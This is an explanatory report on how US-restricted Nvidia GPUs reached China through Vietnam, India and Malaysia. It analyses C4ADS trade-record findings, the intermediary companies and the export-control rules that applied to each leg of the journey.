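# How restricted Nvidia chips reach China through Southeast Asia: the C4ADS findings of September 2026

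## What are restricted Nvidia chips, and how does transshipment work?

Nvidia, a California company, designs the processors used to train and run many of the world's AI systems. Since 2022 the United States has required an export licence for the fastest of them. According to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a fact sheet from the Washington research group C4ADS, officials refuse licences for China by default but can approve exceptions. Chinese buyers still obtain the chips, some through other Asian countries.

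The same group, C4ADS (2026), traced part of that trade in *Covert Compute*, a report dated 9 September. Its evidence includes 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS classes all three transit countries as Southeast Asian, although India is not. The total is small compared with the flows that US prosecutors allege, so the significance of the findings depends heavily on what such records can establish.

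A chip is "restricted" if sending it to China requires a US licence at the time of shipment. Nvidia's A100 has been restricted since October 2022, so sending one to Shanghai in 2021 broke no such rule. The newer H200 still needs a licence, but a seller can now hope to get one. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China, as The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) recounts, and licensing in January 2026 reopened the route, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). All 50 shipments in the C4ADS set date from before that licensing began.

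### The chips and how Nvidia sells them

The restricted chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on a screen, which requires doing the same simple calculation for many points at once. Training an AI model also requires enormous numbers of similar multiplications and additions, so a GPU does it far faster than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. An "AI accelerator" is a chip designed mainly for this work. Its value depends on how many calculations it does per second, how much data its memory can hold, and how fast the memory can deliver that data, since the chip sits idle while it waits.

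Four names come up again and again in the smuggling cases:

- The A100, of the generation that Nvidia calls Ampere, is the oldest. It has 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Wikipedia's *Nvidia DGX*.
- The H100 followed in 2022 and opened the Hopper generation. It is roughly three times as fast as the A100 at the arithmetic of AI training.
- The H200, which Nvidia (2023) announced in November 2023, is an H100 with better memory: 141 gigabytes against 80. The two are otherwise identical, according to CRN's *Nvidia's H200 GPU To One-Up H100 With 141GB Of HBM3e* (2023).
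- Blackwell is the generation that Nvidia launched in 2024, with chips such as the B200. Nvidia rates a board of eight B200s at 72 petaflops (thousand trillion calculations per second) in a low-precision format common in AI. That makes 9 per chip, where Nvidia gives just under 4 for an H200.

Nvidia has since introduced a newer generation, Rubin, so the A100s and H100s in older trade records are some way behind its best products. Chinese institutions were still buying A100s in the second half of 2025 or the first days of 2026, according to the procurement contracts in the C4ADS fact sheet.

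The smallest unit of sale is a single card that slots into a standard server. The server maker QCT, for instance, lists a machine that accepts card versions of both the H100 and the H200. The next largest unit is the baseboard, a circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs so they can work together on one model. The Wire China reports that Lenovo supplied 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million, or $180,000 each, in an October 2024 sale that later figured in a US criminal case.

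Many buyers want a complete server, which other companies build by adding ordinary processors, drives and cooling to Nvidia's board. Several of the large builders are Taiwanese, including GIGABYTE, whose *HGX & OAM Server* catalogue offers machines for both H200 and Blackwell boards. SabrePC's *NVIDIA HGX Solutions* page lists servers with eight H200s from about $253,000. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found average about $268,000 in value, so a shipment of average value could be a single server of this kind. Nvidia's top-of-the-range liquid-cooled system connects 72 Blackwell GPUs and is much harder to disguise.

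Because of this packaging, a customs entry or purchase contract may list a server's model number but not the chips inside it. In the Chinese contracts that C4ADS examined, restricted GPUs were often part of large orders covering many products and vendors. C4ADS counts only the chips that a document explicitly mentions, which is one reason it believes its totals are too low.

Nvidia often doesn't sell directly to the organisation that will run its chips. Its direct customers include distributors, server manufacturers, system integrators (firms that assemble computing equipment to order), cloud companies and AI developers, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*. The company has to estimate where some of its products end up. For fiscal year 2026, it attributed 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers to end customers in the United States and Europe.

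### The journey of one server

In a hypothetical example, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's high-end processors, makes eight H100 chips, and a second Taiwanese company assembles them into a server. The assembler sells the server to a regional wholesaler, which finds a buyer in Malaysia that says it is fitting out a data centre.

To get the server to Kuala Lumpur, the distributor hires a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others. The forwarder books the flight, prepares the customs papers and may take charge of the goods on the way. The papers name a consignee, the company that will receive the goods, which at this stage is the Malaysian buyer.

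Taiwanese customs officers record the shipment as an export, but US regulators use the word more narrowly. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an export of goods is a shipment out of the United States, while a shipment from one foreign country to another is a re-export if the goods are subject to US rules. Those rules can apply to the invented server even if it has never been in the United States, because they cover certain foreign-made goods that contain US parts or depend on US technology.

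A few weeks later the Malaysian company sells the server to a trading firm in Hong Kong, and a second forwarder flies it there, which is another re-export. The Malaysian customs record now lists the Hong Kong firm as consignee, and it may list the forwarder as the sender instead of the company that made the sale. The trading firm, which has no data centre, sends the server by lorry to a university in Shenzhen, which installs it. The university is the end user, the organisation that runs the chips, and its name need not appear in the Malaysian papers.

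On US licence applications, the Bureau of Industry and Security distinguishes between the intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee and the end user. An intermediate consignee, such as a bank or forwarding agent, takes possession of the goods only to pass them on. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives the goods on its own account, and it may or may not be the end user. Customs entries in other countries need not follow these definitions, so the consignee in a trade database could be any of the three.

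An unnamed end user is also not proof of wrongdoing. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023) describes a foreign reseller that refuses, for competitive reasons, to tell its American supplier who its customers are. The supplier shows due diligence by asking, but it may not get an answer. An honest supplier may therefore not know where its goods go after the first sale.

If the Malaysian buyer had sold the server to another company in Malaysia, the sale would not appear in customs data because the server would not have crossed a border. US regulators would call the sale an in-country transfer, which is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country.

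### When transshipment becomes diversion

Transshipment means sending goods to their destination through a third country, and it is lawful in itself. Companies do it because a hub has better flights or because the regional distributor keeps its warehouse there. Many GPUs also go to Southeast Asia to stay, so a shipment to Kuala Lumpur is not unusual in itself. In the first quarter of 2025 Taiwan exported $3.6 billion worth of GPUs to Malaysia, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. Malaysian data-centre operators told the magazine that they comply with US rules, but others in the region described easy workarounds.

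Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a destination or user that the export rules do not allow. In the invented case, the server was diverted because it reached Shenzhen without a licence. When the diversion began depends on what the parties intended. If the distributor had planned the Shenzhen delivery from the start, Malaysia was only a stop on the way. Under Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, a re-export that will pass through one country to another counts as a re-export to the final destination. If the Malaysian company really meant to run the server, and sold it only when the data-centre project collapsed, then the flight from Taiwan was a genuine delivery to Malaysia and the diversion began with the resale. The customs entries could look the same in both cases.

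Chips can reach China through a third country without being diverted. An H200 shipped through Hong Kong in 2026 within the terms of its licence would only be transshipped, as would weaker chips that need no licence. Before calling a shipment diversion, an analyst has to know which chips it contained, where they ended up, and whether anyone held a licence for them when they moved. C4ADS does not apply this distinction quite consistently. It lists its 50 shipments under "Diversion and/or Transshipment" but then describes all of them as diverted.

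### The regulator and the researchers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. It decides which goods need a licence for which destinations, and companies apply to it for those licences. US-origin goods stay under its rules however many times they change hands, according to its *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015), and a foreign company that ignores those rules risks civil penalties or the loss of access to US exports.

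BIS can also look for the goods themselves. A 2018 law allows its officials to investigate abroad, check a buyer before granting a licence, and verify afterwards that a shipment is where it should be. An inspection of exported goods is called an end-use check. The officials are supposed to respect the host country's laws as far as possible, so in practice they need some cooperation from its government.

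C4ADS, the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, has no powers of this kind. It is a nonprofit whose analysts work from what they call publicly available information. Its *About Us* page mentions corporate registries and satellite imagery, and C4ADS also describes tracking down hard-to-find trade data and digitising company files by hand. Chips are a small part of its work. In 2024, 14% of its spending went to work on wildlife trafficking, another 14% to illegal fishing, and 19% to counterproliferation and "malign state influence", according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

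In 2024, C4ADS supported a *New York Times* investigation in which analysts searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for restricted chips and servers that would contain them. C4ADS then found a Vietnamese company in trade records that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan, with markings that indicated restricted Nvidia chips inside. *Covert Compute* draws on the same sorts of sources, combining Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records.

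Much of C4ADS's money comes from governments. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) invites public donations and mentions that the US government classes it as a low-risk grantee; the previous year's report quotes praise from a "donor at the U.S. Department of State". Tax filings show that C4ADS had revenue of $15.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Center For Advanced Defense Studies Inc*. Impala's *The Center for Advanced Defense Studies* divides this into $6.9 million in government grants, $4.7 million for services, $3.4 million in other contributions and a small amount of other revenue. In 2025 the group spent $5.29 million in US federal awards, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 407898* (2026).

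The US government helps fund C4ADS, which studies how companies get around US controls. In *Our Ethics* (2020), C4ADS promises independence from any funder's agenda but accepts that it may have to delay projects it would prefer in order to carry out funded work. Funding could affect which trades the group chooses to study, and perhaps how readily it uses a word like "diverted", but it doesn't make a customs entry more or less genuine. The ethics statement is careful with such words. It says "Illicit is not illegal" because conduct that violates international norms may be lawful where it happens, and C4ADS does not claim to determine anyone's guilt.

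## What did C4ADS find in the trade records, and who handled the shipments?

In the published summary of *Covert Compute*, C4ADS reports 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The summary does not break the shipments down by country, year or chip model, or name the companies that sent or received them. India is outside ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, so an agreement among ASEAN members would not cover the shipments that went through India, and the summary does not show how many did. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, but the total could include a few expensive servers and many single cards.

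C4ADS writes in its summary that the chips "likely" reach Chinese end users. The caution is fair, since a customs entry normally doesn't show where goods go after the consignee. C4ADS also reports "a consistent pattern of chip movement" but doesn't explain the pattern in the summary. It could mean that the same few companies appear repeatedly, or only that similar goods keep taking similar routes. Fifty entries from two or three senders would look like an organised trade, but if each entry had a different, unrelated sender, that would suggest many small traders had found the same gap.

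The report covers two other pathways. One is direct buying by Chinese universities and research institutions, which C4ADS studied through procurement contracts. Between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, these institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million renminbi (about $1.7 million), according to a C4ADS fact sheet published in July 2026. The buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing, and they often bought from regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

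The clearest example is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute under the industry ministry, which ordered four A100s. Its supplier, Unigroup Guoxin, was not an authorised Nvidia distributor as of June 2026. The fact sheet's other examples are less clear. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia adapted for the Chinese market, but had not yet awarded the contract. Minzu University of China bought a facial-recognition server, for which C4ADS lists no chip model. An order for Peking University's Health Science Centre included an Nvidia network switch, Dell storage and a Huawei server, but no Nvidia GPU by name.

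These contracts identify buyers inside China but not the route the chips took to reach them. C4ADS does not match any of the 56 chips to any of the 50 shipments in its summary, and the two sets of records overlap only in the second half of 2025. The records therefore do not establish that these shipments supplied those buyers.

The remaining pathway involves ownership. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and C4ADS found that its beneficial owners (the people or bodies that ultimately own or control it) may have ties to China. That sum is more than 340 times the value of the 50 shipments, but it measures imports into Southeast Asia, not deliveries to China. A New York Times investigation, which appeared in The Straits Times as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), reported that nearly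 400 servers with restricted chips reached three firms in China tied to Huang, a businesswoman associated with Megaspeed.

### How analysts find a chip in a customs record

When goods cross a border, the exporter or its agent fills in a customs declaration. It typically lists the sender, the consignee, a description of the goods, a tariff code, a quantity and a declared value. Trade-data firms collect these declarations from the countries where they can get them and put them into searchable databases.

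Analysts depend mostly on the description because tariff codes are too broad. A server full of H100s can share a code with an ordinary office server. If the exporter typed "NVIDIA A100", a simple search will find the entry. If it typed only a server's model number, the analyst has to work out which chips that model can hold, then check the entry for details that narrow the choice.

Bloomberg did this in 2024 with exports to Russia, which is also under US chip controls. *Indian Company Allegedly Found Shipping NVIDIA AI Chips From Malaysia To Russia* (Law, 2024) reports that Shreya Life Sciences, a little-known pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, was shipping Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers. Dell offers that model with Nvidia or AMD processors, so the name alone did not identify the chips, but the specifications in the data indicated that 998 of the servers held Nvidia H100s.

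The reporters also traced the servers back to Malaysia, which shipping documents listed as the country of origin for at least 834 of the Russia-bound units. Indian import records for March to August 2024 showed 1,407 servers of the same model arriving from Malaysia, and 1,111 went on from India to Russia. The data came from two trade-tracking firms, ImportGenius and NBD.

This is about as good as customs evidence gets, because an expensive and unusual model entered and left the same country in large numbers, and the origin on the outgoing papers matched the source of the incoming goods. Such checks need individual entries with dates and quantities, so they can't be done with a total of 50 shipments alone.

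Declared values also help show whether the records describe real hardware. An eight-GPU server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so an entry for one at $3,000 would suggest a typing error, an empty case or a false declaration. The average value in the C4ADS set is plausible for real hardware, so the whole set is unlikely to be mislabeled cheap goods, though the average cannot confirm any single entry.

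Searches like these miss disguised chips. A search for "H100", for example, would not have found the Nvidia GPUs in a US case involving a company called Hao Global. The people handling the GPUs relabelled them with the brand name "SANDKYAN" and misclassified them for export, according to Wccftech.

C4ADS could find shipments only in countries whose customs records it could search. Its list of three transit countries is therefore only weak evidence that chips do not also pass through Thailand and Singapore, which are not on it.

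US chip restrictions apply to China "including Hong Kong and Macau", according to a US Department of Justice court filing. A trade record naming a Hong Kong consignee does not show whether the goods later entered mainland China, but an analyst who can establish that a restricted chip arrived in Hong Kong without a licence has found a delivery to a controlled destination.

### The shipments with names attached

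A smaller set of records, published in May 2025, does identify companies. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative group also known as INPACT, searched export data and found six shipments of A100s and H100s bound for two Chinese companies. The shipments were worth $642,060 in total, an average of about $107,000. The group describes four of the six individually. It also found A100s moving from India to Malaysia, which may or may not be part of the same trade.

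C4ADS found a similar case in its 2024 work for *The New York Times*, which identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips in China. The table lists all these records.

| Date | Goods | Sender | Consignee |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and October 2024 | Two shipments, of 8 and 16 A100s | Etron Vietnam Technologies, Vietnam | Elb International, Hong Kong |
| February and March 2025 | "A100 GPU baseboard" and "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100" | United Despatch Agent, Malaysia | Chengdu Huo Feng Technology, mainland China |
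| 2024 | A100s | Beehive Tech Solutions, India | Companies in Malaysia, including Neview Technology |
| Before August 2024 | Servers similar to some marked as containing restricted chips | Unnamed company, Vietnam | Unnamed company, Beijing |

All Eyes on Wagner believes that the Vietnamese shipments stayed within one corporate group. IPC, an electronics trade association, links Etron Vietnam to the website etron-global.com. That site has the same page as etron.cn, the website of Suzhou Etron Technologies, a large electronics manufacturer listed in Shanghai. A press article describes Elb International as a Suzhou Etron subsidiary that buys electronics and develops overseas markets. Etron Vietnam's connection to the group is therefore inferred from matching websites, which are suggestive but weaker evidence than a list of shareholders.

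The same trade data indicate that Vietnam gets some of its A100s from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan, but All Eyes on Wagner does not trace the 24 chips that went to Elb to a particular sale by Nvidia.

Malaysia Airlines flew the two consignments from Malaysia to China, and their labels are harder to interpret. Nvidia has never made a "GeForce H100". GeForce is its line of gaming and creative cards, while the H100 is a data-centre chip. All Eyes on Wagner raises the possibility that someone chose the label to disguise a restricted product. That would have been a poor disguise, because an inspector would search for "H100". A clerk who knew Nvidia mainly for its gaming cards could have written the label by accident. Or the box may have held gaming cards, and "H100" was the mistake. The declared value of that consignment would help to decide between these explanations, but the group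 gives only the total for all six shipments.

The other label, "A100 GPU baseboard", leaves the number of chips uncertain. All Eyes on Wagner takes it to mean a complete A100 card, which has one chip, but a baseboard can carry up to eight. The board could also have been shipped without any chips.

For the buyer, Chengdu Huo Feng Technology, All Eyes on Wagner found only an address in Chengdu's High-Tech Zone. Huawei and other companies signed contracts in May 2022 for a large AI computing centre connected with that zone's development, and the group suggests that the GPUs may have gone to the centre or to other local projects. This is a guess, since an address in the same district does not show that the buyer is connected with Huawei.

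All Eyes on Wagner found the Indian records while looking for the supplier behind the Malaysian shipments. It found that Beehive Tech Solutions, a Mumbai company, had sent A100s to several Malaysian firms in 2024, and that Indian companies import such chips from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan. The group does not show that any chip went all the way from Taiwan through India and Malaysia to Chengdu, and the A100s that Beehive sent may still be running in Malaysia. C4ADS describes its own 50 shipments as going to Hong Kong and China, so it presumably left out movements between transit countries like these.

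The records on the Vietnamese company from 2024 come closer to showing a complete chain. According to C4ADS, they indicated that the company imported the marked servers from Taiwan and also sent "similar server hardware" to a consignee in Beijing. That description leaves open whether the hardware was the servers from Taiwan or servers from the same product line with less powerful chips. Matching serial numbers would settle the question, if the records contained them.

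These cases make the larger C4ADS finding more credible, because a separate group found the same kinds of goods taking the same routes. However, some or all of the six shipments that All Eyes on Wagner counted could be among the 50, since they went through Vietnam and Malaysia, apparently in 2024 and 2025. Adding $642,060 to $13.4 million might therefore count the same shipments twice.

### The companies in the middle

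A customs database lists every sender and receiver in the same way, though the companies do quite different jobs. The significance of a company's appearance in the records depends on its job, and especially on how much it could have known about the goods and their destination.

Affiliates of Chinese manufacturers, as Etron Vietnam appears to be, probably know the most about who receives the chips, since the Hong Kong consignee may belong to the same corporate group. An affiliate may also have a factory and an ordinary import business, so an AI server among its purchases might not stand out. All Eyes on Wagner believes the Etron shipments show Chinese firms that are not under sanctions using their branches elsewhere in Asia to bring restricted chips to China. A manufacturer can also have ordinary reasons to move its own equipment between sites, though that alone would not make the transfer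 legal.

Freight forwarders may know much less. The records list United Despatch Agent, which describes itself as a provider of end-to-end logistics with a focus on electronics, as the exporter. They do not name the company that sold the goods. All Eyes on Wagner argues that this gives the people behind the trade some plausible deniability. That may be true, but a great deal of honest freight moves the same way. A forwarder that received sealed boxes and a client's description might not have known that the contents were restricted, but one that packed the goods itself or wrote the "Geforce" label would find it harder to claim ignorance.

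Large carriers can end up in the same position. The Wire China reports that in the Hao Global case, a logistics company unnamed in the court papers collected H100 baseboards from a Lenovo distribution centre in North Carolina, and the baseboards were then flown from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

Logistics firms can also obscure who received a shipment. One Malaysian consignee entry in the Beehive records names both a trading company, M & S, and a logistics company, TXI Logistics. M & S may have been the buyer and TXI only the delivery address. If so, an analyst who counted only the last company named in the entry would have identified the wrong business.

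Beehive and Neview appear to be distributors, which buy hardware and resell it. In principle, distributors know who their customers are, but they may not know who those customers sell to. In May 2025 BIS published eleven warning signs to help sellers spot risky buyers. They include a customer that began ordering advanced chips only after the controls of October 2022, one that orders commercial quantities for delivery to a residential address, and one with almost no online presence, according to WorldECR (2025), a trade publication on export controls.

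Such signs are useful for deciding whom to question, but honest firms can show them too. ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a month after the first controls, set off a worldwide rush to buy AI hardware, so many legitimate data-centre companies placed their first orders after the date BIS treats as suspicious. The signs can also miss companies worth questioning. Elb International registered in Hong Kong in 2019, three years before the controls, and may belong to a listed manufacturer. Chengdu Huo Feng fits the profile better, because investigators could find almost nothing about it.

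Hong Kong consignees may be purchasing offices, traders or warehouses. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published by the corporate-data firm WireScreen on 24 November 2026, describes several Chinese companies that offer restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers from warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one says it gets its chips from Malaysia. These are sellers' claims, which may be exaggerated, but if they are even partly true, some of the chips that reach Hong Kong leave China again, and a Hong Kong consignee is not proof that the end user is on the mainland.

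A company can also belong to more than one of these groups. Elb is a Hong Kong consignee and, if the press article is right, an affiliate of a manufacturer. The mix of company types makes enforcement harder. If the authorities shut down a small trader, its owners can register another, whereas a listed manufacturer has a business to lose, and a forwarder can often say it relied on its client's paperwork.

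### Could the records have an innocent explanation?

Some of them could. Expensive equipment often travels for reasons other than a sale, and customs databases contain plenty of errors.

Buyers who return faulty or unwanted hardware normally send it back towards the supplier. In the trade data that All Eyes on Wagner examined, the suppliers were in Singapore and Taiwan, so a return to Chengdu would be odd. Hong Kong is more plausible because a distributor could keep a regional depot there, but nobody has produced evidence of one in these cases.

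Repairs are more plausible for a company such as Etron, since electronics manufacturers have technicians and test equipment. A repaired server should eventually return to its owner, so a matching entry in the other direction would support this explanation. Customs forms may also mark goods as temporary exports. C4ADS does not mention in its summary whether it looked for either. One or two repairs among 50 shipments over three years would not be surprising. Repairs are much less likely to account for most of the shipments, because that would require a steady flow of broken AI servers from three countries to places where their owners could not lawfully have bought them new.

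Because of mislabelling, a search for "A100" may turn up a cooling part made to fit an A100, or an empty server that can hold one. It may also miss real chips listed under a vague description such as "computer parts". The average value of the C4ADS shipments suggests that they were not mostly accessories. There could still be a few false matches, because a handful of very expensive servers could keep the average high.

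Licensed trade accounts for little or none of the shipments in these years, when US officials refused licences for China by default. C4ADS's summary does not describe how it checked for exceptions. BIS did approve licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The approvals began only in the last month of the period that C4ADS examined, and the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

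For records from 2026 onwards, analysts will have to give much more weight to the possibility that a shipment was licensed. Researchers cited by the Institute for Security and Technology estimated that the new policy could allow Chinese buyers just under one million H200s. An H200 on its way to Hong Kong may now be part of that licensed trade, and a customs entry that lists only the product and the two companies will not show whether it is.

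The date of each shipment also affects whether the chips in it were restricted. BIS issued a second major set of chip rules in October 2023, which took effect that November and covered chips such as the A800 that the earlier rules had left out. An A800 that arrived in Hong Kong in June 2023 was therefore not yet restricted. C4ADS describes all 50 shipments as restricted GPUs, but without the models and dates, outsiders cannot check the 2023 shipments against the rules in force at the time. This uncertainty does not apply to the A100s and H100s that All Eyes on Wagner found, because both models were restricted throughout 2024 and 2025.

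The innocent explanations might account for some of the shipments on the list, but probably not most of them. This judgement is about the whole list and can't be applied to any one company, because the few doubtful entries could be the ones that name it.

All Eyes on Wagner includes no reply from Etron, Elb, United Despatch Agent, Beehive or Chengdu Huo Feng, and C4ADS's summary includes none from the firms behind the 50 shipments. A company's appearance in a trade record does not prove that it committed an offence. A repair order, a licence or an invoice for a different product could provide a lawful explanation for any of them. For a criminal case, investigators would also have to establish what the people involved knew.

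### Why C4ADS thinks the true figure is higher

C4ADS writes that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume of diverted chips" because it counted only explicitly mentioned chips and analyzed just six months of government records. It also argues that if such cases appear in public records at all, the problem must extend beyond what those records capture.

The six-month limit applies to the Chinese procurement contracts. The trade data run from 2023 to 2025, so a longer search would not necessarily add much to the 50 shipments. The rule about explicit mentions affects the count far more, because it excludes servers listed only by model number, goods with vague descriptions and anything under a false brand name. Smugglers have strong reasons to label shipments in all three ways.

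It is reasonable to infer from the open records that other traders hid their shipments, but the records can't show how many did. People who write "NVIDIA A100" on a customs form are either careless or unaware that they have anything to hide, and more careful traders would leave less evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses other evidence to estimate that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s was smuggled to China through 2025. The 50 shipments, averaging about one server each, would be a tiny sample of that.

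## Which part of the journey does US law forbid?

All 50 shipments in the C4ADS set left Vietnam, India or Malaysia for Hong Kong or mainland China. US law most clearly required a licence for this part of the journey, and did so throughout 2023-2025. The earlier shipment into the transit country was usually lawful if the seller had no reason to think the chips would go on to China. Vietnam is the exception, because from November 2023 sending a restricted chip there required a licence even if it went no further.

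### Why US rules apply to a server made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority over a server that has never been in the United States mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export rules to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The rule has several versions, and the one for AI chips dates from October 2022, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also introduced the first controls on the chips themselves.

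The rule covers products that meet two conditions. First, the product must be a fast enough chip, or a computer containing one, made directly from specified US technology or software, or in a factory whose major equipment comes from such technology. Nvidia's data-centre chips meet the first condition because TSMC's advanced factories depend on American chipmaking tools. The second condition concerns the destination. In the 2022 version, there had to be "knowledge" that the product was going to China, or into a computer that was going there.

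The rule can therefore apply to one leg of a Taiwanese server's journey but not another. If the assembler sells the server to a genuine data centre in Kuala Lumpur, the 2022 version does not apply, although US parts in the server might bring it under US rules in another way. If the data centre later sends the server to Hong Kong, the rule does apply, even if the Malaysian company has never dealt with an American supplier. The question of whether the rule applies does not arise for goods shipped from the United States, such as the Lenovo baseboards in the Hao Global case.

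BIS widened the destination condition to more countries in November 2023 and to the whole world in January 2025. Whether a shipment subject to US rules needs a licence depends on the product, where it is going and who will receive it.

### The shipment into the transit country

The chip controls that took effect on 21 October 2022 were meant to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and surveillance. BIS required a licence for shipments to China but not to its neighbours. (Countries such as Iran and North Korea were already under separate controls.) For about a year, anyone could sell an H100 to a genuine buyer in Vietnam, India or Malaysia without a licence.

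A second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023. It extended the licence requirement to three of the bureau's country groups. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. Countries that also belonged to A:5 or A:6, two groups of favoured partners, were exempt.

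BIS said it wanted to prevent diversion to China through the newly added countries, but it used lists it had drawn up for other purposes. D:1 consists largely of former Soviet republics and present or former communist states, so it includes Vietnam and Laos but not Malaysia or Thailand. India and Singapore are on none of the three lists, and both are in the favoured groups.

The table applies these rules to the country groups listed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) as of 1 January 2024. It covers sales in which the buyer has no Chinese parent company and the seller has no reason to expect a later shipment to China.

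| Destination | Relevant country group | January to 16 November 2023 | 17 November 2023 to May 2025 | May to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | D:1 | No licence needed | Licence needed, approval presumed | Unclear |
| India | A:5 | No licence needed | No licence needed | Requirement not enforced |
| Malaysia | None | No licence needed | No licence needed | Requirement not enforced |
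| Singapore | A:6 | No licence needed | No licence needed | Requirement not enforced |
| Thailand | None | No licence needed | No licence needed | Requirement not enforced |

"Approval presumed" means BIS would normally grant the licence. A real data centre in Hanoi could expect to get its chips, but the seller had to apply first, so officials had a chance to check the buyer. A licence for delivery to Vietnam would not have covered a later flight to Hong Kong. The published trade records don't show whether anyone applied for a licence.

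The 2023 rule also required a licence to supply chips anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, and BIS would deny applications by default. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from setting up data centres abroad and training their AI models there.

This rule could change the legal position of Etron Vietnam, which All Eyes on Wagner linked to two shipments of A100s to Hong Kong in 2024. If Etron belongs to the Shanghai-listed manufacturer Suzhou Etron, any purchases it made from 17 November 2023 onwards needed a licence that BIS would normally refuse, even if the chips had stayed in Vietnam. All Eyes on Wagner does not establish when the chips entered the country. If they arrived before that date, and nobody yet meant to send them on, their arrival was lawful. Megaspeed's ownership matters so much because of the same rule.

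Vietnam may not stay in D:1. President Trump told the Vietnamese leader Tô Lâm in February 2026 that he would have agencies consider taking the country off the D:1 and D:3 lists, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Vietnam Eyes Strategic Tech Leap* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official list of country groups, still lists Vietnam in both.

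### The AI Diffusion Rule

The last column of the table results from a rule that never really came into operation. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into tiers and would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, including all five countries in the table. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

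Chip companies and US allies objected. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The old text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed most of it. For about the last seven months of the period that C4ADS studied, an exporter to Malaysia therefore faced a licence requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce.

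Vietnam's position in those months is harder to work out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said it would drop the Diffusion Rule's *new* requirements, but the licence requirement for Vietnam was older. BIS later applied the same reasoning to Chinese-owned buyers. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, dated 31 May 2026, it told exporters that they still needed licences for such buyers everywhere, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule.

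By the same logic, the requirement for Vietnam should have survived, but the guidance also says the non-enforcement policy covers destination-based requirements, with an exception only for Chinese-owned buyers and those from other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster says the November 2026 rule restores the requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which implies that it had lapsed. A company that shipped H100s to Hanoi without a licence in late 2025 would therefore have had a reasonable defence.

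### The shipment on to Hong Kong or the mainland

None of these changes affected the onward shipment. Since October 2022, sending a restricted chip from anywhere in the world to China, including Hong Kong, has required a licence. This requirement applied equally to shipments from Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

The licence requirement also applies regardless of how the chips reached the transit country. A server that a Malaysian data centre had bought lawfully and run for a year still needed a licence for the flight to Hong Kong. The 2022 rule covers transfers within China too, so it applied to the lorry journey from Hong Kong to a university in Shenzhen.

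If C4ADS has the chip models and dates right, all 50 of its entries record a movement that required a licence, which supports its use of the word "diverted". The customs records cover the leg of the journey on which the law is clearest, so gaps in the records of the chips' earlier travels do not weaken that part of the case.

One narrow exception could account for an entry or two. The 2022 rule let companies service equipment and replace parts in China without an individual licence, if the equipment had arrived there lawfully and its use was still lawful. A Chinese company that bought an A100 in 2021 could perhaps have sent it to Malaysia for repair and got it back. The exception would explain H100 entries much less well, because Nvidia launched that chip in 2022, shortly before the controls.

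### What a seller has to know

Someone who addresses a box to Hong Kong knows where it is going. Cases earlier in the chain are harder. For example, whether the Taiwanese distributor acted lawfully in selling the server to a company in Kuala Lumpur often depends on what the distributor knew.

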